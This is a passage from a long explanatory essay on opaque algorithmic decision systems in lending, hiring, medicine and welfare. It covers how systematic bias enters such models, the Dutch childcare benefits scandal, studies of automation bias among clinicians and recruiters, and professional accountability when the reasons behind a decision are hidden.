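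Cammarata is less pessimistic about full explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. In an early image classifier, almost none of the units in the last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. He found that 99 to 100% of them did after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data. His working hypothesis is that something similar is true of most units in large language models. If he is right, the units have more recognisable meanings than the earlier discussion of features without names suggests, but a lender would still need to know how thousands of them combined to reject one application.

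### What reaches the professional user

A recruiter or loan officer normally has none of these tools. Commercial models run on the developer's or supplier's computers, and customers receive text but not the activations, so they can neither translate the activations nor move them to a neutral point. Some suppliers also show only a summary of the chain of thought. With an open model, a large employer could in principle do this work itself, since Anthropic has released its method for several such models, but it would need specialists and a lot of computing power. Each description takes hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens each, describing every position in a 2,000-token application would take 600,000 tokens for a single layer.

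A loan officer could try the simpler test of changing the name on an application and running it again, if her employer allows it. But the decision might have changed even with the same name, and a gap of 3 or 4 points shows up only across far more applications than she is likely to compare. She can check the facts in the explanation against the file, which would catch a misread payslip or a wrong total. In the janitor's case, this check would have found no error in the income, because it matched the application.

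## How a systematic distortion enters a system and stays out of sight

A systematic distortion usually enters a model when developers decide what it should predict and which records it should learn from. Checking a loan application against the payslips doesn't reveal the distortion, because it tests only the facts in that file. Developers may train the model on an outcome that only resembles the one they want to predict, or include inputs that reveal a trait the model is supposed to ignore. The old records may also contain patterns that give the right answer only by coincidence. Once the model is in use, its own flags may become the next round of training data.

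### A target that stands in for something else

Developers often have no record of the outcome they want to predict, so they train the model on a close substitute for which they do have data. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, published in June 2026, gives two examples: re-arrest as a substitute for re-offending, and benefit claimants' honest mistakes as a substitute for fraud. A substitute can be easy to predict but differ from the intended outcome in ways that hurt some groups more than others.

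The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines commercial software that selects patients with complex needs for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The software calculates a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

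The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They reasoned that patients with the same score should on average be equally ill, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here R is the risk score, Y is a measure of the patient's actual health, W and B are the two groups, and E is the average. The two sides differed. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Closing the gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

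The gap arose because the software predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. On average, Black patients in the study cost more per year ($8,442 against $7,540) but also had more active chronic illnesses (1.90 against 1.20), so spending per illness was roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. Black patients also saw a doctor outside hospital less often and went to the emergency department almost twice as often, as one would expect if they had worse access to routine care.

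The usual accuracy tests would not have revealed this, because they compare the predictions with the target the software was built to predict. If Y in the formula is cost instead of health, the two sides roughly agree. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that models of this kind predicted costs equally well for both groups, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the software would have passed a conventional validation. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had laboratory results and diagnoses, which the software's buyers had no particular reason to compare with its scores. The researchers did not name the product. Eight large insurers and two hospitals declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

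This kind of distortion is comparatively easy to repair once found. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the bias fell by 84% when the researchers stopped predicting cost alone. The data are more than ten years old and do not show how today's products behave, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method for comparing possible targets in advance. The method used only 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, and labelled them with total costs, avoidable costs and number of chronic conditions in turn. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) extends the point beyond race to people who can't easily afford care. They use less of it, so a model trained on spending will underestimate their needs too.

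### Inputs that reveal a protected trait

An auditor would probably check postcode, because it is an obvious proxy for nationality or ethnicity, but a combination of several weak proxies is harder to notice.

Suppose one applicant in five is a foreign national, so the odds that a given applicant is one are 1 to 4. Four details in the file are each twice as common among foreign nationals: a rented home, a recent move, a childminder instead of a nursery, and a long journey to the childcare. Any one of them doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. If the details are independent within each group, a file with all four has odds of 16 to 4, or 80%. A model that adds a few points for each detail will therefore put mostly foreign nationals at the top of its list, although none of the four inputs is a strong sign of nationality by itself.

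Each detail may also be a real sign of mistakes in an application. A long journey to a nursery could mean the child doesn't go there. Removing every input correlated with nationality would then make the model less accurate, and keeping them all would lead to more checks on foreign nationals, including those whose applications are correct.

An input can also distort the output if it is less accurate for one group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Their accuracy varies with skin characteristics, so their readings have been systematically wrong for some racial groups. A model that treats every reading the same way passes that error on, and a doctor who checks the output against the chart will not see the error because the chart contains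 the same readings.

Some distortions are easy to see. British laboratories used formulas for kidney function with a correction factor for ethnicity, which could change whether a patient qualified for a specialist or a transplant. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* reports that the factor has since been questioned. Critics could identify it because it was a named number in the formula. A network that had learned the same correction from old records would have spread it over thousands of weights, leaving no single number to identify.

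### Shortcuts in medical images

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in its training data but has nothing to do with the task, like the snow behind the wolves in the earlier experiment. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists shortcut learning among the characteristic errors of decision-support systems. In scans, the shortcut can be a hospital's mark in the corner of the image or the look of images from a particular machine.

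For example, a developer might collect 1,000 chest scans from a hospital that treats serious lung disease and 1,000 from a screening centre:

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 400 | 600 |
| Screening centre | 20 | 980 |

A common measure of a diagnostic model, the area under the curve or AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A model that ignored the lungs and gave every scan with the hospital's mark a high score would get

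(400 × 980 + ½ × (400 × 600 + 20 × 980)) / (420 × 1,580) ≈ 0.79

Within either place, the model does no better than chance, and it ranks all 20 ill patients from the screening centre below every healthy patient from the hospital. Its overall score still makes it look useful, and testing it on new scans from the same two places would give about 0.79 again, because the mark predicts illness there too. If the two places serve different neighbourhoods, the shortcut also distorts how the model ranks patients from different social groups.

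A trained model would more likely combine the mark with real signs of disease, which makes the shortcut harder to catch. The radiologist sees a high score on a scan that contains a faint shadow, and the shadow seems to explain the score. A heat map may expose a mark in the corner, but it helps less if the shortcut is a slight difference in contrast across the whole image, because there is no single spot to highlight.

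### Flags that become training data

An office learns whether a claim was wrong mainly by checking it, so its records depend on which claims it has checked. If it trains a model on those records and uses the model to choose which claims to check next, an old imbalance in its checking can perpetuate itself.

Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 claims a year to an office, and 5% of the claims in each group contain an error. For historical reasons, the office checks 1,000 claims from group A and 500 from group B. It finds 50 errors in group A and 25 in group B, and records every other claim as correct. In the records, the error rate is now 0.5% for group A and 0.25% for group B, so a model trained on them rates group A as twice as risky. If the office divides each following year's 1,500 checks in that proportion, it will again check 1,000 and 500 claims and find 50 and 25 errors, so each year's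 results will seem to confirm the model.

The imbalance grows if the office checks only the claims with the highest scores. It then makes all 1,500 checks in group A and finds 75 errors. Its records show no errors in group B, because it checked none of that group's claims.

Whether this happens depends on how the office keeps its records as well as on the model. If the office trained only on the claims it had checked, it would find an error rate of 5% in both groups and the distortion would disappear. The distortion would return if staff examined group A's files more thoroughly and so found more errors in each one. Checking some low-scoring claims also helps, because it provides evidence about people the model rates as low-risk. The DWP system that sends caseworkers a random mix of high- and low-scoring claims could provide such evidence if the results are used in training.

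### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for households on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so parents may have to repay some of it. In 2013 the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to decide which applications staff should check by hand. The two main accounts of the model are the Dutch data protection authority's July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

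The office trained the model on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and kept adding new examples. Training produced a scorecard with several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. Each indicator was worth a number of points, and the total was converted into a risk score between 0 and 1. One employee said that the 100 highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers each month. The office also told the Dutch ombudsman that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8.

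One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An extract from the May 2018 scorecard shows 8 points for one value of this field and −1 for the other. The 8 points presumably went to non-Dutch applicants, since they received higher risk scores. Applications with a missing or unknown nationality also got 8 points.

Entitlement to the benefit depends partly on the right to live in the country, so the office could have defended an indicator for that right. But the field did not measure it. A German citizen registered in Utrecht or a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit was as entitled to the benefit as a Dutch neighbour, yet got the extra points. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed out that an indicator combining nationality with registration or residence status, which the office never used, would have predicted entitlement better. The authority concluded that the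 indicator the office did use was unnecessary and discriminated by nationality, but did not find enough evidence to call it racial discrimination.

A high score could hold up a family's payment while the office asked for documents. The caseworker who reviewed the application could not see which indicators had produced the score. In the tax authority's words, the employee "does not know why the system selects a case". According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what was wrong with their application or which document was missing often got no answer. They also did not know that an algorithm had selected them.

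The secrecy was unnecessary, because the scorecard was a table of points, much like the one SCHUFA now publishes, and anyone who had it could have seen how many points citizenship counted for. Amnesty cites the case as a reason to ban black-box systems and self-learning algorithms from such decisions, and warns that nobody may understand how a self-learning system reaches a decision. That can be true of other systems, but here the office had the explanation and did not show it to the people who needed it.

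### What the model did and what the rules did

The tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and some lost their homes or fell deep into debt. Much of this harm came from decisions that officials and politicians made without the model. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim all the benefits a family had received. The authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, and this requirement rewarded staff for reclaiming money whether or not the accusation was correct.

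Staff also labelled parents accused of fraud as having shown "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without verifying it, if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. Since poorer families received more benefit, they crossed these thresholds more easily. An applicant the office had picked at random would have faced the same rules.

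The number of files is another reason to think that the model accounts for only part of the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 6,900 between January 2013 and October 2018, when the citizenship indicator disappeared. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The comparison is rough, because the 0.8 threshold may have produced many more checks in some months, and some of the 42,000 parents may not have had a valid claim.

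In January 2021 the cabinet admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or dual nationality. The citizenship indicator cannot explain this for Dutch citizens with a second nationality, because the model counted them only as Dutch. Searches by staff are a likelier reason. For instance, after one fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials requested data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Their own quick scan then found no link between nationality and abuse.

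Amnesty accepts that the model was a small part of the scandal, but argues that it selected people partly by nationality and that selection exposed them to everything that followed. This is persuasive, because if foreign parents were more likely to be checked, they were also more likely to lose everything over a missing signature, even if every caseworker treated every file alike.

### How the government responded

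In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office said that this answer had not been entirely complete. The junior minister responsible, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, apologised in July 2020 and called the findings very serious. She added that the government did not know how the higher chance of a check had affected individual parents.

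The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused. When Amnesty sent its findings to the government that summer, the government disputed the link between the model and nationality. It argued that recording whether somebody is Dutch does not make nationality a risk factor. It also pointed out that the regulator had not found officials ending benefits because of nationality, and that the model had no data on race. The first argument fails because the points depended on nationality, even though the model treated all foreign nationalities alike. The regulator's finding is correct about the caseworkers but does not cover how files reached them.

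Whether the practice was racial profiling is harder to settle. Amnesty says it was, because it regards nationality as part of ethnicity. The regulator treated the two separately and found no evidence that the office had intended or could have foreseen a distinction by race. In December 2021 the Dutch State Secretary for Finance reminded parliament that the government had accepted the regulator's conclusions.

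Retraining ended this distortion, but only after at least two and a half years. In 2018, it showed that citizenship no longer helped to predict errors, and the office dropped the indicator. The tax authority said this was because better forms and public information had reduced mistakes. If citizenship had gone on predicting errors, nothing in the procedure would have removed it. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* describes a "discriminatory loop", in which the model's self-learning reproduced the original bias. Such a loop was possible, since staff checked the applications with the highest scores and the results could serve as new examples. But the indicator's history does not fit a loop that only gets stronger.

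### Why one file at a time shows nothing

A small distortion, such as nine extra points, changes the outcome only for applications already close to the threshold. Those applications also have several other warning signs, which the caseworker will find on opening them. The head of the Dutch benefits office said, as reassurance, that citizenship alone was never enough for a high score. But this also means that every selected application contained something else that could seem to justify the check.

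The caseworker also doesn't see the files that the model didn't select for review. An application from a Dutch parent with the same warning signs and a slightly lower score went through automatically, so nobody compared it with the one the caseworker received.

An official might still hope to notice a pattern after enough cases. Suppose she approves about half of all applications on a model's advice, and the model favours one group by 3.7 percentage points, the gap that Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion. After 100 files from each group, she compares the two approval rates. The standard error, which measures how far such a difference typically strays from the true one by chance, is

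√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.071

or about 7 points, almost twice the gap itself. Her figures could easily show an advantage of 17 points for the favoured group or of 10 points for the other. In about three cases out of ten, they would point in the wrong direction. A standard significance test would detect the gap only about 8% of the time.

To have a good chance of finding it, she needs many more files. The number per group is

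n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where p is the approval rate and d is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.037, n is about 2,900, or 5,800 files in all. If only one applicant in ten belongs to the smaller group, the total rises to about 16,000.

Twenty-nine officials with 100 files from each group would together have enough files to detect the gap. But somebody would have to record which group each applicant belonged to and combine the results, and none of the officials has a reason to do this if their own decisions look sound. Even if somebody did, the gap might have an innocent cause, such as a difference in income or debts between the two groups.

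Medicine has the same problem. Hospitals were already using a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when an outside evaluation measured its AUC at 0.63, worse than that of the imaginary scan model that used only the hospital's mark. Sánchez notes that doctors can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but that in routine use nobody had detected the model's decline across the patient population.

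People outside an organisation sometimes see a pattern more clearly than those inside it. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens reports that a nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their childcare benefit, almost all of them of foreign origin. The nursery knew far fewer families than the tax authority did, but it could see them together, and the pattern was much larger than 3.7 points. The cause may have been a group investigation by staff rather than the model.

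### Running the same file twice

An official needs far fewer files to detect a distortion if she runs each application twice with one detail changed, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Most of the variation between two groups of applicants comes from differences in their incomes, debts and jobs, which cancel out when she compares two versions of the same application.

In the religion experiment, about 14% of the decisions changed between the two versions. This share replaces 2p(1 − p), which was 0.5, in the formula:

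n ≈ 0.14 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.037² ≈ 800

So 800 applications, each run twice, are as informative as 5,800. Running each one twice also rules out an innocent difference between the groups as the explanation for the gap.

Many of those changes happened by chance, but a fixed scorecard always gives the same application the same score. If a Dutch caseworker had been able to enter one application twice, once as Dutch and once as non-Dutch, the caseworker would have seen the nine-point difference on the first attempt.

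This test misses some distortions. In the example of the four weak proxies, the model has no field for nationality, so there is nothing to switch. Changing the rented home to an owned one would reveal the points for renting, but not that the four inputs together identify foreign nationals. The test would also not reveal a badly chosen target. The hospital software could have given the same score to a Black and a White patient with identical insurance claims and still have underestimated the Black patient's needs, because the claims themselves reflected unequal care.

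### Distortions that began with people

Most of these distortions started with human decisions. The health system had spent less on Black patients before any software learned to predict its spending. The Dutch government says that the citizenship indicator went into the model because of what inspectors had found in earlier checks. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* argues that a doctor's diagnosis may reflect the patient's circumstances or a shortage of resources before it becomes the label from which a model learns. It is therefore unfair to compare a biased model with an imaginary neutral official. A defender of such models can add that they at least make the bias measurable.

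The Dutch investigation supports this defence. The regulator obtained eight scorecards, from March 2016 to April 2019, and could establish when citizenship counted and, for May 2018, how many points it was worth. It could not establish this for decisions made by staff, which cannot be rerun with a different nationality in the file. In July 2013 an official had ordered a monthly overview of applications by nationality, but an employee later deleted the searches, citing privacy rules. The regulator could not find out whether the searches had run every month or what colleagues had done with the results.

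A model makes the bias it inherits more uniform and harder to see. Inspectors differ, and a family that meets a suspicious one this year may meet a fair one next year. A scorecard applies the same biased scoring to every application in the country and hides where that scoring came from. A colleague could have challenged an inspector who said that foreigners make more mistakes, but the caseworker in the benefits office saw only that the file had been selected.

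Measuring the bias also requires outcome data that the biased decisions did not produce. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the costs with blood tests and diagnoses. A benefits office usually has records only of the errors its staff found in the files they chose to check. It could not tell from such records whether foreign parents really made more mistakes before 2018 or whether inspectors had looked harder for their mistakes.

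Finally, detecting a distortion requires someone who can inspect the system. The tax authority had the scorecards in 2017, when it gave the regulator the wrong answer about nationality. In July 2020, almost two years after the authority had stopped using citizenship as a factor, the public learned how much weight it had carried.

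## How professionals use outputs they cannot check

Most organisations leave the final decision to a professional, sometimes because the law requires it and partly because they hope she will catch the system's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Whether the reviewer catches mistakes depends on what she does when the output conflicts with the evidence in the file.

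### Defer, ignore or investigate

A doctor reads a scan, forms a view and then opens the output of a diagnostic tool. If the two agree, she feels surer and moves on, which is reasonable unless both have made the same mistake. If they conflict, she knows that one of them is wrong, but the tool gives no reasons that would help her tell which, and she has already looked at the scan. She can defer to the tool, ignore it or investigate further.

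Suppose that she gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, the tool gets 85% right, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 68% | 12% |
| Doctor wrong | 17% | 3% |

Consider a doctor who is right about 80% of patients on her own and uses a tool that is right about 85%. The two disagree about 29% of patients. If she always defers to the tool, she gets 85% right but gets wrong the 12% that only she had right. If she always ignores it, she stays at 80% and misses the 17% that only the tool had right. If she investigated every disagreement and always resolved it correctly, she would reach 97%, but she would have to take a second, longer look at 29 patients in every 100.

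Deferring to the tool takes no extra time and raises her accuracy by five points on average, to 85%. But if the tool is right only 60% of the time for some group of patients, deferring lowers her accuracy for that group by 20 points, and she cannot tell from a single output that a patient belongs to it.

### Three radiology departments

Radiologists in the lung, breast and pediatric departments of one American teaching hospital responded very differently to three tools that were about equally opaque. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 of them for ten months from January 2019, spending more than 500 hours in the departments and taking notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. All three tools used neural networks, had good published accuracy figures and gave no reasons for their results. In each department, the radiologists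 formed their own view before they looked at the tool's result, and in most cases the two conflicted.

The lung tool drew circles around suspected nodules, small spots that may be cancer. When it circled a spot where a radiologist had seen nothing, he zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changed the contrast and compared older images. One radiologist rejected one of three unexpected circles and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another worked out that two marks were bits of protruding bone, which can look like nodules. These radiologists regularly changed their minds after these checks, and they felt more certain even when they overruled the tool.

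The professionals still did not know why the tool had drawn a circle, but they could check whether it was right about the circled spot on the scan.

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day and had less than three minutes for most. Their tool marked many areas that they had already judged harmless, so they glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They also ignored the tool when it left a worrying area unmarked, because they did not think a missing mark could justify skipping a biopsy. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about an area that the tool did not mark, and a colleague judged the area benign on the new images. Following the tool might have spared the patient the second visit. Without long-term health records, nobody could say whether the tool had been right.

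Radiologists in the third department judged a child's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook images, one for each year of age. Their tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", a level of precision that they did not use and could not interpret. One radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool put it close to 10. She checked the same X-ray against the same book again and kept her answer. The tool's developers could produce maps of the areas of an X-ray that had most affected its answer, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

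Lebovitz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The lung radiologists believed that their tool found things they missed, the breast radiologists had the least time, and a CT scan can be re-examined in many more ways than a single X-ray. The study cannot separate these reasons, because each department had its own tool, task and workload. It also cannot show that the lung radiologists became more accurate. The difference between departments still shows that opacity alone does not determine how professionals use a tool.

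Using the tools took extra time in all three departments. Doctors normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in doubt, but they got one from the tools on every patient, even in easy cases. A manager who buys such a tool to speed up the work may then press doctors to spend less time on each case, which they can do most easily by skipping the checks.

### Experts who overturned their own correct readings

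Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. It can make a person follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. To measure the first kind of error, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI prediction on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds each for half of the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one kind of DNA test requires that level.

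In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, participants followed the AI across the 25% line, where treatment decisions change, and reversed their earlier answer. They corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct answer 38 times, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7%. Yet the average error of their estimates fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

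The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so the risk must be higher for a correct expert who receives wrong advice. But estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, and some participants would probably have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on a second look anyway. How many is unknown, because nobody repeated the task without the AI.

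Time pressure did not change the rate, with 19 overturned answers in each condition. But when participants adopted wrong advice, they were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

In a later analysis of the same data, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, looked at how far people moved towards the AI's number. A common measure is the weight of advice:

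weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

The weight given to advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 10%, and she settles on 20%. The weight is (20 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.5. If the true figure is 28%, her error has grown from 2 percentage points to 8, even though she moved only halfway towards the AI's estimate.

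Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more so under time pressure. They call this anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate toward a number one has just seen. They cite work suggesting that moving halfway toward advice is sensible when the advice is well meant and independent, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. But halfway is too far when the advice is bad, and an expert who cannot see how the AI counted the cells has little basis for judging whether its advice is good.

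Participants with more experience relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Participants who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a confident decision did not show that someone had checked the advice.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Clinicians may also use a systematically biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would notice such bias and whether explanations would help them. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 572 clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each diagnosed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure.

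Six of the cases came with an AI prediction, some from an ordinary model and others from a model with a built-in bias. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see the predictions either alone or with an image explanation, a heat map over the chest X-ray.

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided level when they used the ordinary model with its explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they used the biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. On these figures, clinicians using a tool that was biased for about 28% of patients and sound for the rest would be no more accurate overall than without it.

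The explanations failed even though they were not subtle. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted had good reason to distrust the prediction. To recognize this, she had to know what a sound model's heat map would look like and treat an odd one as a warning about the model rather than a clue about the patient.

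### Reviewers and biased recommendations

Hiring offers a simpler test, because researchers can make the candidates equally good. Wilson and colleagues showed 528 people a job description and five résumés, and gave them four minutes to choose three to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equivalent work histories, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Each participant did this four times, first with no recommendations and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

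Since people had to choose three, those who avoided the unqualified candidate always picked two from one group and one from the other. For well-paid jobs, the likelihood of picking two white candidates was as follows:

| AI recommendations | Likelihood of picking two white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% |
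| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its preferences almost exactly. Neither their hiring experience nor their beliefs about race and status made a detectable difference. Even people who called the recommendations poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

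This is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. The four candidates were equally qualified, so a participant who followed the AI was not overriding a better judgement. She had four minutes to choose, and the recommendation was an easy way to break the tie. She also saw each level of bias only once, so a severely biased pair of recommendations looked like any other pair. The participants were recruited online and paid $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and a recruiter who must work with the person she hires might assess the candidates more carefully.

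But real shortlists also contain many near-ties. The participants' choices roughly balanced out without the AI, but with it, hundreds of people who had no common preference leaned the same way.

### Whether opacity is the cause

People may follow wrong outputs even when they can see some of the reasons, as an experiment with a more readable tool suggests. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of software that reads a child's medical notes, underlines the sentences that match official criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis by the published rule. A language model labels the sentences, and that step remains opaque. The doctor can still see every labelled sentence and the count, and can use a slider to make the labelling stricter.

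Twenty-one clinicians made 84 decisions, half of them with the software. They were right 57% of the time with the software and 67% of the time without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the software's suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their training were still right in 67% of cases, while trainees were right in none.

The published percentages fit only one set of counts, in which the 0% comes from just four decisions that trainees made with wrong advice. Four mistakes are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a person can have the evidence and the counting rule on the screen and still accept a wrong answer. A doctor who knows little about autism may not see that an underlined sentence describes ordinary shyness.

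Automation bias is also older than today's neural networks. Researchers first described it in aviation. A 2012 review that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that doctors gave up correct answers for wrong computer advice in 6 to 11% of cases, a range that includes the pathologists' 7%. A 2017 review found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%.

In Virginia, judges who sentence people for certain non-violent crimes receive a risk score from a worksheet that anyone can read. It adds up points for factors such as age and criminal record. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in 2019 that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. However, the judges remained lenient to young defendants, whom the worksheet rates as high-risk, and seemed to use the scores less over time. Courts have long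 treated youth as grounds for a milder sentence, so the judges had their own reason to depart from the score, unlike the recruits in the résumé experiment.

To isolate opacity, researchers would have to give people the same advice on the same cases, show the reasons to only some of them, and make some of the advice wrong. Few studies do all of this:

| Study | Some advice wrong or biased | Compared advice with and without reasons |
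|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital patients | Yes | Yes |
| Rosbach and colleagues, tumour cells | Yes | No |
| Wilson and colleagues, résumés | Yes | No |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism | Yes | No |
| Strep throat screening | No | Yes |

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, in the last row, reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the trial was correct. Explanations could therefore have raised accuracy just as much by making people more likely to follow the advice as by helping them think. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects.

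In other studies, explanations added little. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a heat map was added, but the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Leroy and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. Wilson and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance, and conclude that the effect depends on the type of explanation and the task.

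Automation bias can occur without opacity, and heat maps do not reliably correct it. This does not mean that opacity is unimportant. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model but not how the model interpreted them, so Jabbour and colleagues tested a partial explanation, not a model whose reasoning users could read. Opacity also prevents professionals from settling a disagreement with a tool by examining its reasons. The lung radiologists could still check the tool's claim against the scan. A caseworker with a risk score of 87 can do neither, because the score does not refer to any particular page of the file.

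*Critical Engagement (2025)* argues that doctors can engage critically with a model's recommendations and improve their own practice only if they understand how the model reaches them. The lung radiologists are a counterexample to the strict version of this claim. The claim is more convincing for predictions about the future, such as whether a patient will deteriorate overnight, because doctors cannot confirm them by re-examining today's evidence.

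### Responsible for a decision without its reasons

*Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) uses a hypothetical case in its argument about British hospitals. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired, unwell and slightly confused. An AI triage system rates her risk of sepsis as low, so staff put off a senior doctor's review in favour of patients with higher scores. Hours later she goes into septic shock. It turns out that she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the system relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. Nobody can establish why it gave so little weight to her confusion, and the supplier refuses to disclose how the model works.

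The hospital has a legal duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, it must apologise to the patient and explain what is known about what happened. Under guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, doctors are also responsible for decisions they make with digital tools. Ibrahim and Hudson argue that an opaque system undermines both obligations, because the doctor has to answer for a decision whose basis she cannot question.

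They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Doctors often do not know why a patient got worse, and they can be candid without knowing. But when a doctor misjudges a patient, colleagues can ask her what she saw and how she reasoned. With an opaque system, they argue, the design prevents such questioning. They hold that a meaningful explanation must include the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the system's known reliability for similar patients.

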